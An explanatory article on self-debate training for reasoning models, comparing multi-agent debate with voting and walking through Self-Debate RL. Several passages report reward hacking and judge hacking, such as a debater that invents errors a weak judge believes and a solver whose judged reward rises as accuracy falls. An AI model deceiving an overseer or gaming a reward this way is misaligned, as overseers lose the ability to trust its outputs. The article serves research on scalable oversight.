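# Training Reasoning Models by Self-Debate

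## What self-debate training is, and the two kinds of debate it serves

Self-debate training is a way to improve a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. During training, the model reads solutions or arguments written by copies of itself, responds to them, and learns from how well its responses score. The aim is to prepare it for debate, which can mean two different activities. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and vote. In judged debate, two models compete to convince a judge.

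A small algebra question shows the difference. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k). They had already trained the model with their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. The k terms add up to 2k and the constants to 2, so the answer is 2k + 2. Some copies gave that answer. One simplified the expression correctly, but then picked out the coefficient of k and gave 2 as its final answer.

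### What each kind of debate does with the disagreement

In multi-agent debate, every copy gets the question again, together with its own last response and the responses of the others. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) prompts each copy to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. This can go on for several rounds, after which the most common final answer becomes the group's answer. No copy has to defend a side, so the one that said 2 and the ones that said 2k + 2 are all free to change their answers.

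After the exchange, more of the five copies gave the wrong answer than before. Liu and colleagues suspect that length contributed, since wrong responses were much longer than right ones and so made up most of what each copy read.

In judged debate, the same disagreement becomes a contest. One debater argues for 2k + 2, the other argues against it, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The contest is zero-sum, so a debater never gains by conceding. A judge who is bad at algebra can still decide this case correctly, because a good debater can point out that the question isn't about a coefficient. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training on such a game in the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

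The two debaters can have different roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), "Alice" writes a solution, "Bob" criticises it, and a weaker model decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sample that decision eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Papers use the term "debate" inconsistently. Wynn and colleagues use "multi-agent debate" for both activities and note that some people call the cooperative one "deliberation". Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, specify that they mean debate in a deliberative sense and don't claim that agents persuade each other. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) separates systems in which a judge selects the most convincing argument from systems that vote or converge. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for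 debate methods, sorts them into collaborative and adversarial, but its adversarial methods are meant to prevent groupthink rather than to help an overseer. For training, the useful distinction is whether a model is rewarded for winning by persuading somebody, as it is in judged debate but not in multi-agent debate.

### The vocabulary of training

Self-debate training is a form of post-training that works by reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for everything that comes after pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages. Self-debate training can be described as "pre-training against its own arguments" as long as "pre" means before the model meets other agents.

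In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the "policy". The RLHF Book's *Definitions* formally describes a policy as a probability distribution over possible completions, π(y | x), which gives the probability of each text y given a prompt x. A sampled response is one random draw from that distribution, so the same model can produce 2k + 2 on one attempt and 2 on the next. This randomness makes self-debate possible, because the "copies" are usually several draws from one model.

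The trainer gives each sampled response a number, the reward, and adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely. What counts is how a response did compared with the others for the same prompt. This relative score is the advantage, and Liu and colleagues compute it with a widely used formula:

advantage = (reward of this response − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

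Suppose the model samples eight responses to the algebra question. Two of them say 2k + 2 and earn +1, and six say 2 and earn −1. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards each of the rare correct responses and more weakly away from each wrong one. If all eight had been correct, no response would have beaten the average and the model would have learned nothing from the question, so disagreement among the copies is useful even before they debate.

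Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a response by checking its final answer against a known correct one. According to the RLHF Book, the name dates from work on the Tülu 3 models in the fall of 2024. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes the reward from another language model that judges the response.

Preference tuning uses comparisons in which a person or model has marked one response as better than another. Some versions first fit a separate reward model to those comparisons, while others, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), update the language model on them directly.

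In self-play, a model trains with or against a copy of itself that improves along with it. Kenton and colleagues use one set of weights for both Alice and Bob, so every training step changes both players. Judged debate is part of scalable oversight, the wider research programme on how a weaker overseer, human or machine, can supervise a more capable system.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

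A claim that debate training "works" might be an answer to any of these:

1. Does the trained model answer better on its own?
2. Does a group of such models answer better together?
3. Does a judge who reads their arguments reach truer verdicts?

Answering alone is the simplest to measure, by accuracy on single responses. Group performance is harder to measure because a group can beat its members without debating. Liu and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary RLVR baseline, which they built from the larger Qwen3-8B-Base and trained on maths without debate. Its single answers were right 52.7% of the time on average across four maths benchmarks. A majority vote, which takes the most common of many independent answers, was right 58.0% of the time.

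So debate should only get credit for what it adds to a vote. The debate gain is the accuracy after debate minus the majority-vote accuracy of the same agents' first answers. In a separate test with five copies of that baseline model, which had already had a good deal of successful maths training, the vote scored 54.2% and accuracy after one round of debate was 53.6%, a debate gain of −0.6 percentage points.

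A plausible reason is that a model that trains alone only continues its own reasoning, so it gets no practice in deciding what to do with someone else's. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this on 15 open models. They took questions that a model could already solve, cut its reasoning off partway, and inserted reasoning about a different question. Then they checked whether the model returned to the original question. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at maths with an average benchmark score of 82.6%, recovered only 33.4% of the time. The far smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% on the same benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time.

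Li and Goyal also took questions that a model almost never solved and started it off with part of a stronger model's reasoning, but this did not help much either. On the maths questions common to all the models in this test, no model solved more than 9.2%. These tests insert outside text into the model's own reasoning, which is more intrusive than showing it a peer's labelled answer, so the results are not a reliable guide to debate performance. Still, they strongly suggest that skill at solving problems does not by itself bring skill at using others' solutions.

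A judge can improve without the debaters getting better at either kind of answering. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) trained no models, yet found that debate helped a weaker judge when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

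In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained their debaters, but each debater had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A model trained this way is not trying to answer the question. They found that the training made judges more accurate, but left open whether the debaters themselves became better at the task.

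The reverse also happens. In one experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge was especially weak and the prompts told both players to mislead it. Alice learned to ignore her instructions and solve the problems, and her peak accuracy roughly matched that of a debate with ordinary prompts. But Bob kept inventing errors, the judge kept believing them, and its verdicts were worse, which Alice's accuracy alone would not have revealed.

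A debater that can identify the correct answer may still fail to convince a judge of it. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the same researchers trained him on correct labels, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade, but they did not establish the cause. Multi-agent debate gives a model no particular practice at persuading a weaker judge, because its readers are as capable as it is and the vote doesn't depend on whether a weaker reader could follow the argument.

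### Choosing where the reward comes from

The first question in planning such training is whether the answers can be checked. Nearly every other choice depends on this, because it determines whether the reward can come from an answer key or must come from a judge or from agreement among the copies.

There is a strong case for using an answer key if one exists. Software compares the final answer with the reference and returns a reward, so the model cannot raise its score by being persuasive. The comparison can allow for differences in form. Pulici and colleagues, for example, first convert answers to symbolic expressions, so that 2 + 2k counts as 2k + 2. Even Kenton and colleagues, whose paper is about training with a judge, say that one would simply use correct labels where they exist. But because the software checks only the final answer, a response that reaches 2k + 2 through two errors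 that cancel out earns the same reward as a correct derivation. That is a problem if the goal is to improve the quality of the argument.

Without an answer key, a trainer can still reward each response for matching the answer that most copies give. This needs no second model, but the reward is only as reliable as the majority answer. If enough copies had switched to 2 in the algebra example, an agreement reward would have trained the model to say 2. Wynn and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu in which agents in the minority tended to conform to the majority whether or not it was right, and rewarding models for agreeing would presumably make that worse. The method also needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers, so it doesn't suit tasks like summarizing a long document, where copies will hardly ever write the same text.

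The remaining option is a judge, which can score nearly anything, including summaries, open-ended research and questions that involve competing values. Judged debate is mainly meant for tasks like these. However, the reward then depends on the judge's assessment, so a model can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is known as judge hacking.

The kind of debate and the source of the reward are separate choices, although answer keys are mostly used with multi-agent debate and judges with competitive debate. The training reward can also differ from the measure used for evaluation. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers to their maths problems, but trained with a judge's reward and used the answers only to measure accuracy. When they trained a solver this way without an opponent, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. A team training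 a model to summarise documents would have no answer key, so it would see only the rising reward.

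## Checking first whether debate adds anything to a vote

A majority vote takes little compute and no extra training. Debate needs more compute because every copy of the model has to read the others' answers and write again. So before training a model for multi-agent debate, it makes sense to check how much debate adds to a vote. With models that have no debate training, it usually adds little and often makes the result worse.

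### The original protocol

The standard form of multi-agent debate comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). One of its examples, a debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard, shows why people hoped debate would do better than a vote. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer takes 20 minutes to restart, and she has to begin again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard answered 100, so a vote could only have chosen a wrong answer. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer of 160 minutes, made up of 40 wasted, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file.

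In the main tests by Du and colleagues, three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo debated for two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, debate scored 81.8% and a majority vote scored 69.0%. On 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, but each of these two scores has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the gap between them could easily be chance. Du and colleagues also found that the copies agreed with each other rather readily, sometimes settling on a wrong answer and confidently affirming it. Prompts that made the copies slower to agree led to longer debates and better final answers.

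### A larger comparison favours the vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran a broader test. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, separately, five of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, on seven benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions each. They tried three arrangements: every copy reads all the others' answers, each copy reads only some of the others' answers, or a central copy combines all the answers. Debates ran for two, three or five rounds. They compared the debates with a vote over the five answers the copies gave before any debate.

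The vote had the highest average score with both models. With Qwen, it scored 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the best version of debate and 72.1% for a single copy. With Llama, the scores were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Results varied widely by task, as these figures for Qwen show. In the debates here, each copy read what all the others wrote.

| Accuracy (%) | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Medicine | Common sense | Average of all seven |
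|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 81.4 | 87.1 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| Vote of five | 99.0 | 94.0 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 76.9 |
| Debate, two rounds | 76.0 | 88.7 | 80.5 | 85.7 | 73.8 |
| Debate, five rounds | 67.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 70.5 |

Debate did slightly better than the vote on medicine and common sense but much worse on arithmetic, where five copies of the model scored 99% by voting but 67% after five rounds of debate. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the best debates came within half a point of the vote on both benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried.

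The 2023 experiments may have favoured debate partly because of how the software extracted the final answer from each response. Choi and colleagues scored Qwen on GSM8K in two ways. When they told each copy to put its final answer in a fixed format, the vote got 94.0% and debate 88.7%. When they used the extraction method from Du and colleagues, the vote got 67.0% and debate 75.3%. That method missed many correct answers, which was enough to reverse the ranking. Anyone comparing debate with a vote should check the answer extraction before relying on the scores.

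### Why counting answers leaves beliefs where they were

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of why debate adds so little. In this model, an agent's "belief" in an answer is just the probability that it will give that answer. The agent carries a pseudo-count for each possible answer, as if it had already seen some number of votes for it. Write α₁ for the pseudo-count of the correct answer and S for the total over all answers. The belief in the correct answer is then

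p = α₁ ÷ S

For the algebra question in the previous section, an agent might have 6 pseudo-counts for the right answer, 2k + 2, and 4 for the wrong answer, 2. Its belief in the right answer would then be 0.6. An agent with 600 and 400 pseudo-counts would have the same belief, but a few new answers would hardly change it.

In a round of debate the agent reads n answers, its own included, and adds one pseudo-count for each. If c₁ of those answers are correct, its new belief is

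(α₁ + c₁) ÷ (S + n)

If five agents all start with a belief of 0.6, an average of three will answer correctly. Three correct answers change the belief from 6/10 to 9/15, which is still 0.6. Four raise it to 10/15, or 0.67, and two lower it to 8/15, or 0.53. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the belief stays at 0.6. In general, the expected number of correct answers is np and α₁ is Sp, so the expected new belief is (Sp + np) ÷ (S + n) = p.

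A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It can rise or fall a lot, but the gambler's expected profit is zero however many rounds are played.

Voting, by contrast, improves the odds. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of choosing the right answer from two candidates, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. With more agents this approaches 100%, as long as the right answer is the most likely one for each agent. Its probability can even be below one half if several wrong answers split the rest. This is the sense in which Choi and colleagues conclude that voting produces nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

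However, the martingale result is almost built into the assumptions. An agent in this model only counts answers, giving one backed by a careful derivation the same weight as one reached by mistake, so it can't learn from an argument. Experiments are needed to show whether real language models behave this way.

The evidence for the martingale model is mixed. The average accuracy of individual Qwen copies stayed at about 80% on medicine through five rounds, as a martingale predicts, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, single copies scored 81.4% working alone but averaged 54.0% in the first round of debate, a drop that a martingale doesn't predict. Reading other answers seems to make weak models less accurate on some tasks.

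### Adding a private critique

Liu and colleagues extend the model with the thing it leaves out. After reading the others' solutions, an agent also makes its own assessment of them, its private critique, and adds some pseudo-counts on that basis. The update becomes:

new pseudo-counts = old pseudo-counts + private critique + w × (number of agents giving each answer)

The weight w sets how much the agent cares about the headcount. Let m be the total number of pseudo-counts that the critique hands out in a round. A critique that merely repeated the agent's existing belief would give m × p of them to the correct answer. The critique advantage, δ, is how much more than this the correct answer gets on average:

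δ = (expected critique pseudo-counts for the correct answer) − m × p

The total evidence that the agent adds in a round, from critique and headcount together, is C = m + w × n. The theorem is that the belief in the correct answer changes, on average, by

δ ÷ (S + C)

The headcount is no longer in the numerator because, as before, on average it only confirms what the agents already believed. If δ is zero, this is the martingale again. If the agent tends to fall for bad arguments, δ is negative and debate lowers its accuracy.

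For example, suppose S is still 10 and the belief is still 0.6. The agent reads five answers with w = 1 and has a critique budget of m = 2, so C = 7. A neutral critique would give 1.2 of its 2 pseudo-counts to the right answer. If this agent is a somewhat better critic and gives it 1.6, then δ = 0.4. The expected rise in belief in the first round is 0.4 ÷ 17, or about 0.024. S is then 17, so the expected rise in the second round is 0.4 ÷ 24, or about 0.017. After two rounds, the expected belief is about 0.64.

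Ten rounds at this rate would bring the belief to about 0.70, with almost a quarter of that gain coming from the first round. Liu and colleagues show that with a steady δ, the total gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But δ can't stay steady forever, because the critique adds only m pseudo-counts and so δ can never exceed m × (1 − p). In this example, once the belief reaches 0.8, the critique would have to put all its pseudo-counts on the correct answer to keep δ at 0.4.

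### What the theorem takes for granted

The formula requires that the agents whose answers an agent reads have, on average, the same belief as the agent itself. Identical copies that all read one another satisfy this. Mixed groups generally don't, and then a further term appears, which pulls each agent towards the group:

w × n × (average belief of the agents it reads − its own belief) ÷ (S + C)

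Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.7 reads a group whose average is 0.6. The group's pull on it is 5 × (−0.1) ÷ 17, or about −0.029, which more than cancels the 0.024 from its good critique. The same group would pull a weaker agent up. So a strong model can get worse by debating weaker ones even if it is good at judging arguments.

The condition can also fail among identical copies if each reads only some of the others' responses, because they see different evidence and diverge. This may not matter much over a few rounds. Choi and colleagues tested such an arrangement on formal logic by rerunning the next round of debate five times from the same point, and average accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points.

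Another assumption is that every agent adds the same amount of critique, m, in every round. Liu and colleagues point out that m could vary, though the notation would be messier. The harder case is when a critique's weight depends on whether it is right. In their algebra example, the wrong responses were much longer than the right ones. If long, confident errors carry more weight than short correct solutions, the average share of the critique that goes to the right answer is no longer enough to predict the change in belief.

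The most important gap is that the theory doesn't explain how training would improve critique. Liu and colleagues title one of their propositions "Training increases critique advantage", but it assumes that training makes δ positive and derives that beliefs then improve. They support that assumption empirically, with the debate gains they measured afterwards.

### Agents that agree too much

An agent's own belief is only half the story, because the group's answer comes from a vote, and a vote works best when the voters make different mistakes. Debate gives all of them the same material to read. Liu and colleagues describe the effect with an effective group size:

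effective size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ measures how strongly their answers are correlated, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. Five agents with ρ = 0.5 count as 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent voters. Adding agents helps little, since even a thousand agents with that correlation count as fewer than two.

The effect appears even in the simple counting model. Before debate, the five agents are at 0.6 and their vote is correct 68.3% of the time. After one round, they all hold the same new belief, which may be higher or lower than 0.6, and they tend to be right or wrong together. Their vote is then correct 67.5% of the time, although the average belief hasn't changed. The correlation is only about 0.02 because these agents do nothing but count. Real models copy each other's reasoning, so they can become far more alike.

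Shrinking gains from critique and growing similarity between agents plausibly explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse, a pattern Liu and colleagues saw on three of their four maths benchmarks. But the mathematics doesn't predict when accuracy will peak. Their result on correlation is an upper bound on the vote's error rate, and it is very loose for small groups. With five independent agents who are each right 80% of the time, and two possible answers, the bound is above 100%. It shows the direction of the effect but can't be used to predict the accuracy of a particular debate.

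### What a better protocol can achieve without training

If agents abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones, one might fix the rules of the debate instead of the model. To measure how much this could help, Choi and colleagues first used the answer key to freeze any agent that reached the correct answer, so that it could not change its answer later. Over five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the plain vote. Nobody can do this in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much accuracy is lost when agents give up correct answers or never settle on them.

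The practical versions used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These versions scored 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% that the same model scored by voting without debate.

Rewording the prompts did no better in tests by Liu and colleagues. They took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on maths without debate, and prompted it to reflect or to verify step by step. After one round of debate, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points below the vote with the reflection prompt and 0.7 points below with the verification prompt. This model gained 2.6 points when each copy read only some of the others' responses, but a smaller Qwen model lost 1.8 points with the same change.

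The best recent case for changing the protocol is TrueMAD, which Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Answer Sharing*. They argue that ordinary debate shows every agent the same answers but makes no agent responsible for examining a particular one. In TrueMAD, each agent writes separate advice to every other agent before anyone revises. The agent can support the recipient's reasoning, attack a specific step, suggest a refinement or ask a question, and the recipient can ignore the advice.

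Bao and colleagues tested this with four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered in five rounds, including the first. Accuracy after the final vote was higher than with standard debate, rising from 29.6% to 34.8% on AIME, a set of hard competition maths problems, and from 52.9% to 56.7% on graduate-level science questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it rose from 76.5% to 78.0%, about as much as results varied between runs. The average gain was 3.52 percentage points.

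The way agents changed their answers is more informative. In standard debate on AIME, an agent with a wrong answer was 0.85 times as likely to correct it as an agent with a right answer was to abandon it. With TrueMAD, the ratio was 1.96. When only one of the four agents had the right answer, TrueMAD also raised the chance that at least one more would have it in the next round from 25% to 55%. In the theorem's terms, TrueMAD seems to raise δ without any training.

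Some of the improvement could have come from extra computation, because TrueMAD adds 12 pieces of advice before each revision. Bao and colleagues checked this with two alternatives that used the same number of extra model calls. One produced general notes on the group's answers, and the other had each agent critique itself three times. TrueMAD's individual agents beat the first by an average of 2.57 points and the second by 3.19, so it seems to matter that the advice is about a specific peer's reasoning.

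Clear responsibilities may matter outside question answering too. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, studies cooperative teams of agents that have each had alignment training. It examines diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others, as a cause of misaligned behaviour. One takeaway is that giving a single agent authority over the outcome can prevent this. Safe conduct differs from accuracy on maths problems, and TrueMAD puts no agent in charge, but it does make each agent responsible for advising one particular peer at a time.

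### The fair rival is a larger vote

All these comparisons give debate more compute than the vote. When five agents answer and then debate for one round, they write ten responses, while the usual baseline, a vote over their first answers, uses only five. That baseline is right for measuring the gain from debate, but somebody deciding how to use a fixed amount of compute should compare the debate with a vote over ten independent answers.

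In the running example, debate improves on the initial vote but does worse than a vote over the same number of responses. Five agents at 0.6 vote correctly 68.3% of the time. One round of debate with δ = 0.4 raises each agent's belief to about 0.624, and if the agents somehow remained independent, their vote would then be right 72.2% of the time, a gain of almost four points. But the debate uses ten responses in total, and a vote over ten independent answers at 0.6, with ties broken at random, is right 73.3% of the time.

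Even comparing debate with a vote over ten responses slightly favors debate, because the comparison counts only the responses and ignores the compute used to read them. Each agent in the second round has to process five full solutions. When Liu and colleagues ran debates with seven agents, they had to lower the limit on response length to fit the model's context window, and some responses were cut off.

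Liu and colleagues do not report a vote over ten answers. The closest result they report is a larger vote, with 32 answers per question on three benchmarks and four on the other. For the 4-billion-parameter model without debate training, the vote over five answers scored 52.8%, debate scored 52.9%, and the larger vote scored 56.2%. They ran the larger vote with different evaluation software, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that extra votes still improved accuracy when debate did not. TrueMAD also lacks a comparison with a vote of equal size. Its four agents produce 20 answers and 48 pieces of advice per question, so the fair comparison would be a vote over 68 answers.

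The best reason to keep working on debate is that larger votes converge on whatever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more votes only make the error more certain, and the group needs some way to recognise the better argument in the minority. TrueMAD made modest progress on such questions. On AIME problems where at most one of the four agents was right at the start, its final accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 7.6% for standard debate.

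## Training a model on its own disagreements when answers can be checked

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning trains a model to recognise the better of two arguments. The model solves a maths problem several times, reads two of its own solutions and answers again. Its initial and later answers are both scored against an answer key. Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland released the method in January 2026 under a different title, and renamed the paper *Learning from Self-Debate* when they revised it. In the terms of their theorem, the training aims to make the critique advantage positive.

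Earlier attempts to train for debate mostly added a second model to combine the answers, or trained a team of agents with different roles. This method trains one model, which has to be good at both solving problems alone and debating.

### Scoring the first eight solutions

The training problems come from DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 maths questions that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built for *DAPO*, a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning models. They collected the questions from the web and competition sites. Many of the answers were fractions or roots, which software can misread, so they had a language model rewrite those questions to have integer answers.

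In one of their examples, the original question is to find the smallest possible value of x when x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. The equation describes a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius √72, so the answer is 11 − 6√2. The rewritten question gives the form of this answer, k − m√n, and the task is to find k + m + n, which is 19.

Suppose a model samples eight solutions to this question. Three of them give 19. Four forget to add 64 when completing the square for y, get a radius of √8, and answer 15. The last one uses the wrong coordinate of the centre and answers 16. Software compares each final answer with 19 and gives a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

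With three right and five wrong, the average reward is (3 − 5) ÷ 8 = −0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.97. The advantages are therefore:

- for each right solution, (1 + 0.25) ÷ 0.97, or about +1.29
- for each wrong solution, (−1 + 0.25) ÷ 0.97, or about −0.77

For rewards of this kind, the advantages depend only on p, the share of solutions that are right. A right solution has an advantage of √((1 − p) ÷ p), and a wrong one has −√(p ÷ (1 − p)). If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, and the seven wrong ones would have had −0.38 each.

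If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, the trainer replaces the question with another, and repeats this until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. Each question then has at least two different answers for the model to debate.

### The optimiser underneath

This way of filling the batch is called dynamic sampling. It is one of four changes that *DAPO* makes to an earlier algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the same advantage formula.

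Another change raises the limit on how much one update can increase the probability of a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Under the usual settings, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%. A token at 1% can then only reach 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to near certainty. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write, and its samples can become almost identical. DAPO raises the limit on increases to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%. This is particularly important for self-debate, because identical samples would leave no disagreements to train on.

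DAPO also gives every token in the batch equal weight. GRPO first averages over each response, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. With equal weights, a long incorrect response has more influence on the update than a short one.

The last change is a length penalty. Liu and colleagues cap responses at 8,196 tokens and start the penalty 2,048 tokens before the cap. It grows steadily from 0 to −1, so a correct solution of 7,172 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1. The worked example here assumes that all responses are short enough to avoid the penalty.

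*DAPO* reports that Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on the 2024 AIME problems when trained with plain GRPO and 50% with all of the paper's changes. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score from 42% to 50%. The changes were added one after another, so these figures don't show how much each would have helped on its own.

Liu and colleagues add self-debate to DAPO and use DAPO alone as their baseline. The comparison is sensible because both models use the same optimiser and questions, but the debate model gets more training in total.

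### Choosing two solutions to compare

Once the first solutions have scores, the trainer picks two for the model to read. Liu and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the pair.

Random pairing can select any two of the eight solutions, so the circle question has 28 possible pairs. In 15 of them one solution is right and the other wrong, in 10 both are wrong, and in 3 both are right. In nine pairs the two solutions give the same final answer, though their reasoning may differ. Liu and colleagues consider these pairs useful because they give the model practice at confirming an answer, whereas training only on pairs that disagree might teach it to revise every time.

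Frequency-based pairing takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. For the circle question, it always pairs a solution that answers 15 with one that answers 19. The model therefore trains on the disagreement its copies are most likely to have in a real debate, and can't simply confirm an answer that both solutions share. The drawback is that the model never practises on two solutions that agree.

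Neither rule uses the answer key to pick the pair. If only one of the eight solutions is right, the two most common answers could both be wrong, and the model would have to work out the correct answer itself. Such pairs reward problem-solving more than choosing between arguments. Always pairing a right solution with a wrong one would avoid this, but it would also teach the model that one of the two is always right, which isn't true in a real debate.

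With frequency-based pairing, the trainer also has to shuffle the order of the two answers, because the most common answer is usually more likely to be correct. Suppose it is right in 70% of pairs and the other answer is right in the remaining 30%. If the most common answer always came first, a model could score 70% by copying the first answer without reading either solution. With shuffling, copying the first answer would score 50%.

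Order matters even more because the prompt presents the first solution as the model's own previous answer and the second as another agent's. Always putting the common answer first would reward the model for keeping its own answer, and always putting it second would reward switching to the other agent's. Either habit would be harmful in a debate where the model doesn't know whether its own answer is the common one.

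Shuffling the solutions only stops the model from using their position as a clue. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, as in the algebra example at the start, the model could still learn to prefer the shorter one. That shortcut might work on similar questions, but the model wouldn't be critiquing the solutions.

### What the debate prompt asks for

The prompt takes the form of a conversation. It begins with the question and the first solution, then introduces the second with the words "Now another agent provided a different solution". Five instructions follow:

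1. List the key points where the other agent's reasoning or answer conflicts with your own.
2. Criticise those conflicts step by step, pointing out wrong steps, hidden assumptions or errors in the algebra, and explain why they are wrong.
3. If the other agent is right and you were wrong, say so and switch. Otherwise, defend your previous answer.
4. Write a complete solution that resolves the disagreement, reusing correct parts of either response if they help.
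5. Put the final answer on the last line.

If the model's "own" answer to the circle question is 15, a good response should point out that the two solutions have different radii, trace the difference to the missing 64, acknowledge the mistake and answer 19. If the model's "own" answer is 19, the response should identify the same error in the other solution and keep 19.

The instructions fit some pairs badly. Under random pairing, the "different solution" may have the same answer, and the model still has to look for conflicts. When both solutions are wrong, the third instruction, read literally, requires the model to defend its wrong answer, although only a right answer earns the reward. The fourth instruction allows the model some room to start again, and training presumably teaches it to do so.

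At test time, Liu and colleagues replace the detailed training instructions with the usual short one, which tells each agent to treat the other four agents' responses as additional advice. Any skill the model gains in training therefore has to carry over to a briefer prompt and from two solutions to five. They chose pairs because pairs take little compute, and expected the habit of comparing two solutions to extend to larger groups.

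### Scoring the second responses

After reading the pair, the model samples a new set of responses, and the software scores them against the same answer key. Suppose six of the eight new responses say 19, the correct answer. The average reward is now 0.5, so each right response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The strongest push is now away from the few responses that are still wrong after the model has read a correct solution, whereas in the first round it was towards the few correct solutions.

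The trainer compares second responses only with others that answer the same debate prompt. Nine of the 16 responses to the circle question are right, so if the trainer pooled all 16, each right one would have an advantage of +0.88. The three solutions that reached 19 unaided would then have a lower advantage than their original +1.29, only because the model is right more often after reading two attempts at the question.

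Finally, the trainer puts both sets of responses in one batch and updates one model on all of them, so the same weights learn to answer both from the question alone and after reading a disagreement.

However, training rewards a first solution only for its own answer. During the debate, that solution is part of the prompt, so the model gets no reward for making it easy for others to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a related method, ParaGator, which rewards the first solutions as a set. One model writes several candidate solutions and then combines them into a final answer. ParaGator rewards the candidates by pass@k, which measures whether at least one of k attempts is right, and this encourages the model to try different approaches. It rewards the final answer only if that answer is right.

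Self-debate training also stops after one exchange. No other agent reads the second responses, so a misleading critique in one of them does no harm during training, but in a longer debate the other agents would read it next.

### What the reward leaves out

Only the last of the five instructions directly affects the score. If the model ends with 19, it gets the same reward whether it finds the missing 64 and explains it, or ignores both solutions, solves the problem again and invents a criticism of the other agent. The reward is also the same whether the model admits its mistake or silently changes its answer.

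The circle question is an example of this problem. *DAPO* prints the original answer as 11 − 2√6, but the correct value is 11 − 6√2. The mistake doesn't affect the answer key, because 11 + 2 + 6 and 11 + 6 + 2 are both 19. A model that made the same mistake would earn +1, and so would a debater that read the mistake and endorsed it.

Critique may still improve somewhat. When a model can't reliably solve a question, finding the error in one of two solutions may be the easiest way to the right answer, and the reward then favours responses that find the error. But this incentive is indirect and weakens as the model gets better at solving the question from scratch.

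Research on ordinary reasoning training suggests that such indirect incentives are unreliable. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To test whether the model used its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked whether this made its answer less likely. To test whether the reasoning was clear, they removed the answer from it and asked another model to work out the answer, with and without the question.

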